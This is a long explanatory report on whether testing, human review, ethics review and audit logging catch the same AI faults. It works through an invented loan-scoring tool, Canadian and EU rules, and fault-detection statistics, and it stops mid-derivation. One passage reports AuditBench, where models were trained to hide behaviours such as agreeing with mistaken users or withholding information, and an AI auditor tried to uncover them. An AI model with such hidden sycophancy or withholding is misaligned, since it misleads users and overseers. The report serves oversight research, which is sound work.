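# Do testing, human review, ethics review and audit logging protect against the same AI failures?

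## The four safeguards and the rankings in use

Banks, hospitals and government offices now use AI systems to score, sort and recommend, and in some cases to act. They rely on safeguards, meaning measures that prevent, catch or limit harm from a system. Four are common: testing before release, human review of individual outputs, ethics review of the project, and audit logging. Whether one can make up for less of another depends on which faults each can catch. If organizations rank them as weaker and stronger grades of the same protection, a bank with an officer checking every decision may feel free to test less, and a firm with an ethics board may see little point in detailed logs.

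A fault is a defect in a system, in its purpose or in the way people use it. A failure is the harmful event that a fault produces. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure if nothing triggers it, but a single fault can also cause thousands of failures in an afternoon.

### A loan tool with four faults

Suppose a bank buys a tool that reads loan applications, scores each one from 0 to 100 and recommends approval or refusal. The example is invented, but the tool's faults are ordinary ones.

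The tool converts weekly pay to monthly pay by multiplying by 4 instead of by 52 ÷ 12, or about 4.33. Because of this weekly-pay error, the tool credits an applicant on £600 a week with £2,400 a month instead of £2,600. Applicants on monthly salaries get correct scores.

Another applicant's file is misleading because his payslips are genuine, but he lost the job last week. His employer mentions this in a letter scanned at the back of the file. The tool does not process letters, so his score is wrong even though the software works as its designers intended.

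The tool also uses the applicant's postcode. In this bank's region, postcodes predict repayment fairly well, but they also correlate closely with ethnic origin. The bank should not use the postcode, even though removing it would make the predictions slightly less accurate.

Eight months after release, interest rates rise and households that the tool rates as safe begin to miss payments. The tool misjudges them because its developers trained it on years when borrowing was cheap. This fault did not exist on the day of release. Engineers call it drift, which means that the link between the inputs and the outcome changes while the tool stays the same.

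### Who acts, when, and with what power

In testing, people run the system on chosen cases before release and compare the results with a stated requirement, for example that every score falls within two points of the correct one. The bank's staff or the vendor's may do this. If none of the cases includes a weekly-paid applicant, the testers won't see the weekly-pay error. A failed test can hold back the whole release if the manager who signs it off treats the result as binding. Once the tool is live, the testers have no say over any particular loan. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments should test the measures they have adopted to reduce risk as well as the system itself.

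Human review (often called human-in-the-loop) means that a person checks an individual output or action and can change or stop it before it takes effect. At the bank, this person is the loan officer, who has the application, the score and the rest of the file. She has full power over that loan but usually cannot change the tool. A job title is not a reliable way to tell whether someone has this power. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a set of proposed requirements for auditors, separates people who only review a system from people who can intervene in its operation and people who have final authority over its actions. An officer who can see a refusal but cannot reverse it gives the applicant no protection, and she is not a human reviewer in the sense used here.

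In an ethics review, a committee or a single assessor judges whether the bank should build or use the tool, and on what terms. The review usually takes place before release and relies mostly on documents that describe the tool's purpose, data, variables and likely effects on people. The reviewers may never run the software. Their power varies widely between organisations. A hospital's research ethics board can refuse a study outright, while many company committees only advise.

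Canada's federal "peer review" of automated systems is partly ethics review and partly audit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, qualified experts check a system's impact assessment and supporting papers for technical soundness and ethical problems, "without necessarily replicating the outputs". Departments should allow enough time for this, for example one to three months. The report goes to the senior official in charge of the programme before launch. The department can reject a recommendation and give its reasons, so the experts advise on the decision but cannot block it.

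An audit log is a record that software writes while a system runs, so that people can later reconstruct what the system and its users did. For each application, the bank's log might hold the input data, the version of the tool, the score, the officer's decision and the time. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a more demanding design for AI agents that help security teams. Its log covers every prompt, retrieval, tool call, human decision and refused request for access. The log is append-only, which means users can add entries but cannot rewrite old ones.

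A log doesn't stop errors by itself; somebody has to read it. That reader may be an auditor, someone who did not build the system and who checks it or its records against a criterion. An audit of the bank's log might find the weekly-pay error in an hour, but the bank would already have sent out the refusals.

### Prevention, detection and correction

Safety engineers sort safeguards by what they do about a failure. Prevention keeps it from happening. Detection brings the failure or the fault behind it to the attention of someone who can act. Correction includes undoing the harm and repairing the fault, two jobs that organisations easily treat as one. When the loan officer notices that the tool has understated a weekly-paid applicant's income and overrides the score, she prevents one failure, but the fault is still there for the next applicant.

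Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw a related distinction between control and oversight in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They use "control" for operational measures that engineers and operators apply before or during a system's work to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or is part of management and governance, and it serves to detect failures, remedy them and create incentives to do better. They add that oversight meant to prevent failures needs control to back it up. If a team attacks a system before release and finds a weakness, this prevents no failures until somebody repairs the weakness or blocks the route to it. Similarly, an ethics committee's objection to the postcode prevents nothing if the developers leave it in.

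The sorting also depends on what counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. Managers can describe the inspector as overseeing the machine from outside or as part of a larger system that includes the machine. Similarly, if the bank counts its loan officers as part of the system, testing only the software leaves out a component that affects every decision.

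### Where the rankings come from

Ranking safeguards is an old and respectable practice in other fields. The best-known ranking is the hierarchy of controls in occupational safety, which the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health publishes in a five-step form. Take a workshop where a cleaning solvent gives off harmful fumes. The employer should first try to eliminate the hazard, by dropping the cleaning step. Failing that, the employer can substitute a harmless cleaner, then use engineering controls such as an extraction hood, then administrative controls such as shorter shifts near the tank, and only as a last resort hand out masks. ("Substitution" in that list means swapping the hazard for something safer. Elsewhere in the present discussion it means dropping one safeguard because another is in place.)

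The order has a sound basis, because an extraction hood protects a tired worker as well as an alert one, whereas a mask works only if the worker wears it every time with a good seal. All five steps deal with the same fumes, so it makes sense to ask which works best. It is not obvious that the four AI safeguards share a target, since a better test suite and a better ethics committee may address entirely different faults.

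Hospitals have a similar scheme. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed an "action hierarchy" for teams that investigate accidents to patients, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement now publishes a version of it. The team sorts its proposed remedies into stronger, intermediate and weaker actions. Stronger actions include physical changes to a ward and "forcing functions", such as a connector that will not fit the wrong tube. Intermediate actions include checklists, software improvements and lighter workloads. Weaker actions include training, warnings, new written policies and double checks by a second person.

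If the hospital ranking were applied unchanged to AI, human review would therefore fall near the bottom, because a loan officer who looks over a score is performing a double check. Yet governments tend to reserve human decisions for their most serious cases, which suggests that they place human review near the top. The two rankings conflict because the hospital one grades remedies by how little they depend on human attention, whereas a government that insists on a human decision-maker may care just as much about having an official who can exercise discretion and answer for the result.

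Maturity models rank organisations by how well they manage something, and consultants and software firms have used them for decades. Manheim and Homewood give one for the supervision of AI, adapted from part of Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model. At level 1, teams have not defined their risks, and any controls they have give false assurance. At level 2, teams publicise safeguards based on an incomplete view of the risks that misses important ones. At level 3, teams map risks and methods correctly and publicly but lack a complete process for monitoring them. At level 4, teams match safeguards to risks soundly, but only for some phases of a system's life or without continuous monitoring. At level 5, teams cover all the appropriate risks they have found themselves and those disclosed for similar systems, and they prepare for risks nobody has yet identified.

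A team moves up the levels in this model by matching more of its risks with suitable methods and keeping those matches up to date. No level belongs to a particular safeguard, so a level 5 bank would still test and keep logs. A bank can't use the model to claim that it is "at the human review level" and no longer needs testing, because leaving risks without a suitable safeguard keeps a team at a lower level.

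### Canada's Directive ranks systems by impact

Canada has the most developed official ranking. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, first issued in 2019, requires federal departments to assess any automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people or businesses, such as those on benefits or permits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the Directive may extend to AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions. The government amended the Directive in June 2025. Systems that departments had built or bought before 24 June 2025 had to comply by 24 June 2026, according to Button, a Canadian company that builds digital services for governments.

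Departments place each system at one of four impact levels, and Appendix C of the Directive lists what each level requires. The rows that bear on the four safeguards look like this:

| Requirement | Level I: little or no impact | Level II: moderate | Level III: high | Level IV: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, two independent reports |
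| Human part in each decision | System may decide without direct human involvement | System may decide without direct human involvement | Human involvement during the process; a human makes the final decision | Human involvement during the process; a human makes the final decision |
| Testing before launch, monitoring afterwards | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Documentation of decisions | Required | Required | Required | Required |

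The peer-review row follows the current guide for reviewers. The wording on human decisions and documentation comes from the 2023 text of the Directive. The June 2025 amendment seems to have kept the same threshold for human decisions, since human intervention also becomes mandatory at Level III in Button's 2026 account. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for that amendment, also included a proposal for people to take part in quality assurance at the lower levels and be able to override the system. None of the four rows includes the power to stop a launch. A Level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

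From left to right, the table ranks systems by the harm they could do and adds safeguards as the harm grows, but it does not rank the safeguards themselves. A Level IV system must have every safeguard that a Level I system has. Testing is required even when a human makes the final decision. The Directive also covers systems where an officer makes the final decision, whereas some laws exempt systems with a human reviewer.

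Testing starts at Level I, peer review at Level II and the human decision at Level III. This order more likely reflects how much time each safeguard takes than how strong it is. A peer review can take months of experts' time, and a human decision requires an official's time in every case, so a government has good reason to reserve them for high-stakes uses.

The cybersecurity design mentioned above follows the same pattern. Agents carry out harmless, reversible actions alone, but an analyst must countersign riskier ones and a named person must explicitly approve the most serious. The log records everything in all three tiers. In its checklist on human intervention, the European Union's data protection supervisor also advises organisations to match the degree of human oversight to the level of risk (EDPS, 2026).

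Canada's scoring rules do allow a small trade-off between safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets a project's level using 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers give a raw score of up to 169 points, and the mitigation answers give a separate score of up to 75. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its raw score. A project with 95 raw points, for example, has 56% of the maximum and falls in Level III, which runs from 51% to 75%. The deduction lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48%. If the reduced score sets the level, as the rules imply, the project drops to Level II, where no human has to make the final decision. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, including audit trails, so good records and careful data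 work can help remove the requirement for a human decision-maker when a project is near the boundary. However, the Secretariat adds that carrying out the measures in Appendix C does not change a project's level, and that only a new assessment can.

There is also a gap at the lowest level, because departments score their own systems. Peer reviewers begin by checking that the score is right, but a project that its department scores at Level I gets no peer review. A serious system wrongly scored as trivial therefore escapes outside review, even though this is the error that most needs it.

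### The European list

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also starts by sorting systems by risk. Once a system counts as high-risk, though, the duties apply together, with no further tiers of safeguards. Providers must run a risk management process that includes testing (Article 9), build in automatic logging (Article 12), design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14), and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarizes the overseers' abilities under Article 14(4) as ranging from understanding the system's limitations to stopping it.

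The loan tool would fall under these rules because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. As the tool's user, the bank would itself have to keep the logs for at least six months (Article 26) and assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it (Article 27). That assessment is the closest thing in the Act to an ethics review. Excellent test results would not excuse a provider for missing logs.

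The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

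A list avoids the mistake of trading one safeguard for another, but it does not specify how good each must be, so a provider could have something to show under every article and still have four poor safeguards. Manheim and Homewood complain that the Act presents human oversight as effective without evidence and without clearly defining what it requires, which leaves standards bodies to work out what meaningful oversight is.

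### The case for a ranking

People who want a ranking have good reasons. Preventing a failure is usually cheaper than detecting it late. A developer who notices the weekly-pay error before release only has to change one number. If the bank finds it a year later, staff must trace every weekly-paid applicant, recalculate the scores, write to the people it wrongly refused and perhaps compensate them. Some of those people will have lost the house they wanted to buy. An organisation with money for only one more safeguard this year also needs some idea of which to choose.

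Buyers and regulators also need something they can compare. A small bank choosing between three loan tools cannot study three sets of test reports and committee minutes, and a supervisor watching hundreds of banks would have even more to read. A level from 1 to 5 is crude, but people can put it in a contract. Manheim and Homewood themselves suggest that a simple figure, coverage multiplied by detection rate and remediation rate, can be useful where nothing better exists. If a bank's safeguards address 90% of its known risks, detect 80% of the failures among those and fix half of what they detect, the figure is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. A buyer can use that figure but can't tell from it whether the gap is the postcode or the drift.

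The argument from cost is strong for the weekly-pay error and the postcode, because both can be found before release. It is much weaker for the misleading file, which arrives with one applicant, and for the drift, which begins eight months after release. Even where the argument holds, it justifies putting some safeguards first but not leaving any out. To drop a lower-ranked safeguard without losing protection, the bank would have to know that the higher-ranked ones catch everything the dropped one would have caught. This report calls that condition nested coverage.

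## What it would take to put safeguards on one scale

A bank manager who calls human review a stronger safeguard than testing could be making any of three claims, each bolder than the last. The first is that reviewers catch more faults than testers on average. The second is that reviewers catch every fault that testers catch, and perhaps others. The third is that the bank can stop testing, because reviewers would catch those faults early enough, and with enough authority, to prevent the same harm. Only the third claim would justify cutting a safeguard, and evidence about averages doesn't establish it.

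Suppose a bank plants 100 faults in a practice copy of its software. Safeguard A catches 90 of them and safeguard B catches 20, so A is far better on average. B adds nothing if A also caught all 20 of those faults, but the two together catch everything if B's 20 include the ten that A missed. The averages are the same in both cases, so the bank has to record which faults each safeguard caught as well as how many.

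Nesting fails if B catches even one fault that A misses, however many more faults A catches overall. Nesting is also hard to confirm, because a bank can compare its safeguards only on faults it knows about. If the bank plants 100 faults and finds no counterexample, nesting becomes more plausible for faults of those kinds, but the bank learns little about the kinds nobody thought to plant.

A full ranking of four safeguards by coverage requires each safeguard to cover every failure that the one ranked below it covers. A ranking by average is always possible, because any four percentages can be put in order.

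### Which safeguard catches which fault in the loan tool

The table shows which safeguards have a real chance of catching each of the loan tool's four faults if competent people carry out each safeguard in the ordinary way.

| Fault | Testing | Human review | Ethics review | Audit of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly-pay error | Yes, if the cases include weekly pay | Yes, if the officer redoes the sum | No | Yes, after release |
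| Misleading file | No | Yes | No | No |
| Postcode | No | No | Yes | Yes, after release |
| Drift | No | No | No | Yes, after release |

Some of these entries depend on how the bank sets up the work. Its testers check scores for accuracy, which the postcode slightly improves. If the bank also required similar refusal rates across ethnic groups, the testers could catch the problem with the postcode. The auditor misses the misleading file because the tool never processed the letter about the lost job, so the log has no record of the letter. The loan officer sees one file at a time, so they have little chance of noticing a pattern across postcodes or a rise in missed payments.

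The audit can catch three faults, human review two, and testing and ethics review one each. But the audit doesn't rank above human review, because it can't catch everything human review can. The officer can catch the misleading file, and the auditor can't. Human review doesn't rank above the audit either, since the auditor can find the postcode and the drift, which the officer would miss.

Further down, nesting does hold in this small set. The auditor can catch the weekly-pay error, which is all the testers catch, and the postcode, which is all the ethics committee catches. But the bank still can't drop testing or ethics review without losing protection, because the auditor acts only after release. To replace another safeguard, the remaining one must also act as early and have at least as much power to prevent the harm.

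### The chance that both safeguards miss

The table shows each safeguard as either catching a fault or missing it, but in practice each has only some chance of catching each fault. The officer, for example, redoes the sum on some files and not on others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) worked out the mathematics of this in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They take two procedures for finding faults in one program, such as testing it and analysing its code, and give each a probability of missing each possible fault. A fault that is hard to find by testing may be easy to find by reading the code.

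Safeguard A misses fault i with probability a(i), and safeguard B misses it with probability b(i). The chance that a randomly chosen fault is fault i is p(i). A's average miss probability, ā, is the sum of p(i) × a(i) over all faults, and b̄ is the same average for B.

The model assumes conditional independence, meaning that B is equally likely to miss a given fault whether or not A misses it. If testers miss the weekly-pay error 40% of the time and officers miss it 50% of the time, both miss it 20% of the time. The assumption is reasonable when people work separately and don't see each other's results. It fails if an officer checks less carefully because she knows the tool passed its tests.

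The bank cannot multiply the two averages just because the safeguards are conditionally independent. Suppose the bank learns that A missed a fault, but not which one. The fault was probably hard for A. If faults that are hard for A are usually also hard for B, B has probably missed it too. The two safeguards can therefore fail together more often than the product of the averages, even if the people involved have never met.

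For a randomly chosen fault, the chance that both miss is the average of the two miss probabilities multiplied together:

P(both miss) = Σ p(i) × a(i) × b(i)

To compare this with the product of the averages, split each miss probability into the average and the distance from it. So a(i) becomes ā + [a(i) − ā], and b(i) becomes b̄ + [b(i) − b̄]. Multiplying these gives four terms:

a(i) × b(i) = ā × b̄ + ā × [b(i) − b̄] + b̄ × [a(i) − ā] + [a(i) − ā] × [b(i) − b̄]

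The next step is to average each term over all faults. The two middle terms disappear, because distances above and below an average cancel out. The average of the last term is called the covariance, which leaves:

P(both miss) = ā × b̄ + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if the same faults tend to be hard for both safeguards, and negative if the faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

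Suppose faults fall into two equally common classes, and each safeguard misses 30% of faults on average.

| Pair of safeguards | A misses (class 1, class 2) | B misses (class 1, class 2) | Both miss (class 1, class 2) | Both miss overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite weaknesses | 10%, 50% | 50%, 10% | 5%, 5% | 5% |
| No particular weaknesses | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 9%, 9% | 9% |
| Same weaknesses | 10%, 50% | 10%, 50% | 1%, 25% | 13% |

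Multiplying the average miss rates gives 9% in every row. With opposite weaknesses, A is 20 points better than its average where B is 20 points worse, so the covariance is −0.2 × 0.2, or −4 percentage points, and the share of faults that get past both falls to 5%. With the same weaknesses, the covariance is +4 points and the share rises to 13%. Out of 1,000 faults, 50 get past the best pair and 130 get past the worst, although a ranking by average would rate all these safeguards equally. Even the worst pair lets through far fewer faults than one safeguard alone, which would miss 300.

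In the same notation, the share of faults that A misses and B catches is the average of a(i) × [1 − b(i)]. B can be dropped without loss exactly when this average is zero, which means B always misses every fault that A ever misses. It isn't enough for A to be better on every fault. If A misses 10% of each kind and B misses 20%, the two together let through 2%, while A alone lets through 10%, five times as many. A and B can catch exactly the same faults in this example, so nested coverage in that loose sense doesn't make A a substitute for B either.

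Littlewood and his co-authors also consider using one procedure twice, with two teams working separately. The faults that the first team missed tend to be hard ones, so the second team finds fewer of them than multiplying the two teams' miss rates would predict. They prove that if a manager has no preference between two rounds of procedure A and two rounds of procedure B, one round of each is better than two rounds of either.

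Repeating one safeguard can sometimes catch more faults than combining two different ones. If A misses 10% of both classes, while B misses 5% of one and 95% of the other, two rounds of A leave 1% of faults and one round of each leaves 5%. A manager with a fixed number of hours might do better to spend them all on A. Average miss rates are therefore useful for deciding where to spend the next hour of work, provided that a second round of A is independent of the first.

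A ranking by average also depends on how the manager counts faults. A safeguard can be good at finding faults that hardly ever cause a failure, so Littlewood and colleagues derive the same results with each fault weighted by how often it causes one. Those weights change from place to place. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program may seem reliable to one user and unreliable to another because they put different demands on it. The weekly-pay error will rarely occur at a bank whose customers nearly all have monthly salaries, but it will occur every day at a bank in a town full of weekly-paid workers. The same four safeguards could therefore rank differently at two banks that use the same tool.

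### Checkers and testers on railway signalling programs

To illustrate the model, Littlewood and colleagues used an earlier experiment on software for railway signals. The experimenters taught 88 computer science students the principles of signalling, then trained half to check code by reading it and half to test programs by running them. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Each person examined two simulated programs, each containing eight planted faults taken from real signalling work. Either method could in principle find every fault.

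Checkers missed fewer faults than testers did in both programs. The table's figures for two rounds of work are calculated from the model, because each student did only one of the two jobs.

| Share of planted faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two rounds of checking | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
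| One round of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One round of each, from multiplying the averages | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A manager who ranked the methods by average would choose checking and, with time for a second round, might order more checking. On Program 2, two rounds of checking would leave 25.3% of the faults undetected, while one round each of checking and testing would leave 17.9%, even though testing is the weaker method. The mix does better because the two methods tended to miss different faults. Checkers missed one fault 15% of the time, while testers missed it 94% of the time. For another fault, the rates were 81% and 28%. On Program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, so the pair did a little worse than multiplying their average miss rates would predict, but one round of each was still the best choice.

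The experimenters had also sorted the faults by type. Four of the 16 faults were in code that used train routes, which are the permitted directions of trains over sections of track. Signalling engineers translate these routes into machine-readable labels, and this translation is a known source of mistakes. Checkers missed 70.4% of the faults in this code and testers missed 29.2%. On the other 12 faults, checkers missed 33.3% and testers 54.6%. Checking did better overall only because three quarters of the planted faults were of the type it was better at catching.

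If half of the faults had involved train routes, checkers would have missed 51.9% on average and testers 41.9%. The ranking would have reversed without anyone becoming better or worse at the job. For this mix of faults, Littlewood and colleagues also calculate that two rounds of testing would leave 19.2% of the faults, slightly fewer than the 19.4% left by one round each of checking and testing. That calculation treats all faults of a type as equally hard to find, which makes repeated rounds look better than they are. With the separate miss rate for each fault, two rounds of testing leave about 23.4% and one round of each leaves about 19.5%, so combining the methods still leaves fewer faults.

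The participants were students doing a simplified task, and 16 planted faults are too few for precise estimates. The experiment also can't confirm conditional independence, because nobody measured whether a checker and a tester working on the same copy of a program missed the same fault. The reversal between the two types is harder to explain by these limitations, because the gaps are 41 and 21 points in opposite directions.

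### Bug-finding tools, reviews and tests

Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests*, looked at defects that programmers had made during their ordinary work. They studied four web systems from the telecommunications company O2 Germany and one program written by students in Munich. They ran three automatic tools that scan code for suspicious patterns, and experienced developers helped them decide which warnings were real. They also ran several hundred test cases across the projects. On one small project, three developers, including the one who wrote the code, held a review meeting.

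The tools found 585 real defects, the review 152 and the tests 32. Sorting the defects by severity gives a different picture.

| Severity of defect | Tools | Review | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes the application | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Gives a wrong result | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| Handles errors badly | 40 | 0 | 7 |
| Breaks rules of good structure | 32 | 14 | 0 |
| Makes the code harder to maintain | 501 | 112 | 0 |

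Ranking the methods by total defects exactly reverses their ranking on defects that crash the application, so the method that found the most crashes comes last. The review ranks first on wrong results. The tools' total is large because it includes things like unused variables, which make the code harder for the next programmer to work on but don't harm users.

The totals also put the review at a disadvantage, because it covered only one project of just over 3,000 lines, while the tools and tests covered all five projects, more than 120,000 lines in total. If the developers had reviewed everything, they might well have found more than the tools did.

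The tools and the tests found no defects in common. All eight crash defects that the tools found were database connections that the program never closed. A program with this defect runs normally until many people use it at once, and the researchers did no tests under heavy load. The tests mostly found inputs that the program accepted without checking. However, they found defects in only two of the five projects. As Wagner and his co-authors acknowledge, most of the software was mature, and with so few test findings, the lack of overlap is less surprising.

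Coverage was close to nested in the project that the developers reviewed. The review found every type of defect that the tools found there, plus 17 other types, but it missed individual defects that the tools caught. The tools found seven variables that the program set up and never used, while the reviewers noticed only one. Unlike tools, reviewers tire of looking for the same trivial thing.

A team that dropped the tools on that project would have missed six unused variables. A sensible manager might accept that, especially since two thirds of the tools' warnings were false alarms on average. Not every practical decision requires strict nesting, but it matters more when the missed defects could hurt someone, and a manager can't predict from one review of one small program whether they could. Wagner and colleagues recommend running a tool before the review so that the reviewers can concentrate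 on logic.

A larger comparison found even less overlap. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, searched for security flaws in OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. Tools that scan the source code found 823 flaws, 822 of which no other method found. People who attacked the running system by following their experience and hunches found only 185 flaws, but 165 of these were among the more severe, while the scanners found 142 that severe. People who worked through written test cases found only 37 flaws, but these covered nine standard categories of security risk, while every other method covered seven. Automated attacks on the running system found 23 flaws, of which 13 were new.

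The best method thus depends on which of three reasonable measures is used. The scanners found the most flaws, the free attackers did best on severe ones, and the written test cases found the widest range. The study covers one system, and students on a security course did much of the manual work, so another team might get different totals. But student carelessness is unlikely to explain why the scanners found almost none of the same flaws as the other methods.

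Averages across many studies hide the same variation. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, drew on 68 papers and found that tests miss about 50% of defects on average, and inspections of documents or code miss about 66%. Across studies, the share that inspections missed ranged from 7% to 92%. With a range that wide, how well a method is carried out probably matters more than which method is used.

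Wagner found only one study that broke down results for both testing and inspection by type of defect. In that study, testing against a specification missed 33% of defects in the order of a program's steps, while inspection missed 57%. Inspection did better on defects in the connections between parts of a program, missing 53% while testing missed 69%, and slightly better on calculation defects.

### What carries over to AI

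The programs in these studies follow written rules, and the methods are all ways of finding faults in code. An AI system can also fail because its training data were unsuitable, because conditions changed or because someone misused it, so the percentages above are not estimates for the loan tool. The formula still applies, because it requires only a set of possible faults, a miss probability for each safeguard on each fault, and conditional independence.

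The formula also has limits that matter more for the four AI safeguards than for two ways of examining a program. It treats a fault caught before release the same as one caught a year later. It also requires an estimate of how common each fault is. A software team can get that from past projects, but an organisation using its first AI system has no such record.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, asked software maintainers to judge changes that AI agents had written to solve real programming problems in the software they maintain. The changes had already passed automatic tests, but the maintainers would have refused about half of them, so the tests evidently missed problems that the human reviewers caught. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after criticism, so newer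 agents might do better.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the closest AI counterpart to the railway experiment in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. They then had an AI investigator try to find the behaviour in each model. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it had only ordinary chat with the model, and in 30.9% when it also had conversations that Petri, an automatic auditing tool, had already run with the model.

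On average, the extra material made the investigator slightly worse. But with it, the investigator found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 with chat alone. For another behaviour, withholding information to protect animals, the extra material reduced successful attempts from 60 of 64 to 37. A company that chose the set-up with the better average would pick chat alone and miss the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in most attempts.

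The investigator with the Petri conversations missed some of what the other one found, even though it could do everything the other could. This happened because it spent its effort on ideas taken from Petri and asked the models roughly a third as many questions of its own. Giving an inspector more resources therefore doesn't guarantee that it will catch everything a less-equipped one would. The results come mainly from one base model with implanted behaviours, and the investigator was a small AI model, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger systems.

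Other researchers have measured positive covariance between AI checks. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) compares two ways of choosing between AI-written designs for computer chips. One runs each design on generated tests, and the other uses an AI model to reason about whether the design is correct. Both checks chose a wrong design in 16.1% of the cases where a right one was available. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 9.4%, the product of their separate error rates. The two checks start from the same written requirement, so if it is ambiguous, both can misread it in the same way.

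Ambiguous instructions also caused failures in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated a 1986 experiment. In the original, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their versions failed together more often than they would have if the failures were independent. The 2026 study used AI coding agents instead and ran 48 of their programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Models from different companies wrote the programs in three programming languages, but many of the shared failures traced back to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

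Backup still helped a great deal. When the researchers grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from about 387 per program to 131 per group. Positive covariance makes a second or third safeguard less valuable than one would expect from the averages, but seldom worthless.

An organisation can measure the effect directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to AI models that write software and AI models that check it, and proposes a ratio. The numerator is the share of cases in which the writer makes a flaw and the checker misses it. The denominator is the writer's flaw rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate on flaws planted separately. A ratio of 1 is consistent with the writer and checker failing independently, and a higher one means the checker is worse at spotting this writer's flaws than the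 planted ones. The same calculation gives 1.7 for the two chip-design checks and 0.8 for checkers and testers on the second railway program.

Ghanem expects high ratios where the models share training data or a vendor, and warns that a person who sees the machine's verdict before forming a view may make the same errors. He also suggests that models from one source will fail together across writing, defending and attacking software, but presents this as a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured all three roles together.

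## Testing before release

Suppose the bank tests its loan tool on 3,000 old applications whose correct scores its staff have worked out by hand. If every score must be within two points of the correct one, a single score that is three points off means the tool fails the test.

The test result applies directly only to those 3,000 applications. To conclude anything about next year's applicants, the bank has to assume that they resemble the old ones and that a score within two points of the correct one is what it wants from the tool.

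### Error rates and differences between groups

Testing is the only one of the four safeguards that can measure how often a system goes wrong before it affects anyone. An auditor can calculate the same rates from a log, but only after the bank has refused real people.

Testing can reveal a difference in error rates between groups that a loan officer can't measure. For example, a lending tool might wrongly refuse 6% of reliable borrowers in the north of a region and 9% in the south. If testers run it on 2,000 past borrowers from each half, all of whom repaid, they can expect about 120 refusals in the north and 180 in the south. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. An officer who sees 20 reliable applicants from each half in a month can expect one or two wrong refusals in each group. She also doesn't know which applicants would have repaid, whereas the testers use loans that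 have already ended.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran a test of this kind on a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool is made by Epic Systems, which sells medical records software. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool scored patients every 15 minutes during 198,494 hospital visits in 2024. The software stored the scores without showing them to doctors, so a bad score could not harm anyone.

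The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The tool's AUC was 0.89 overall, 0.88 for white patients and 0.92 for Black patients. The researchers link such differences to how common sepsis was in each group.

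The type of visit made a larger difference. The AUC was 0.92 among people whom the emergency department treated and sent home, but only 374 of those 135,163 visits involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.75 among people admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for nearly three quarters of all sepsis cases. Much of the good overall figure therefore came from telling very sick people apart from people well enough to go home, which a doctor looking at one patient's score could not have discovered.

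### What a run without failures proves

If a system fails each case independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5%. At any higher failure rate, a test with no failures would happen less than one time in 20.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

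p ≈ 3/n

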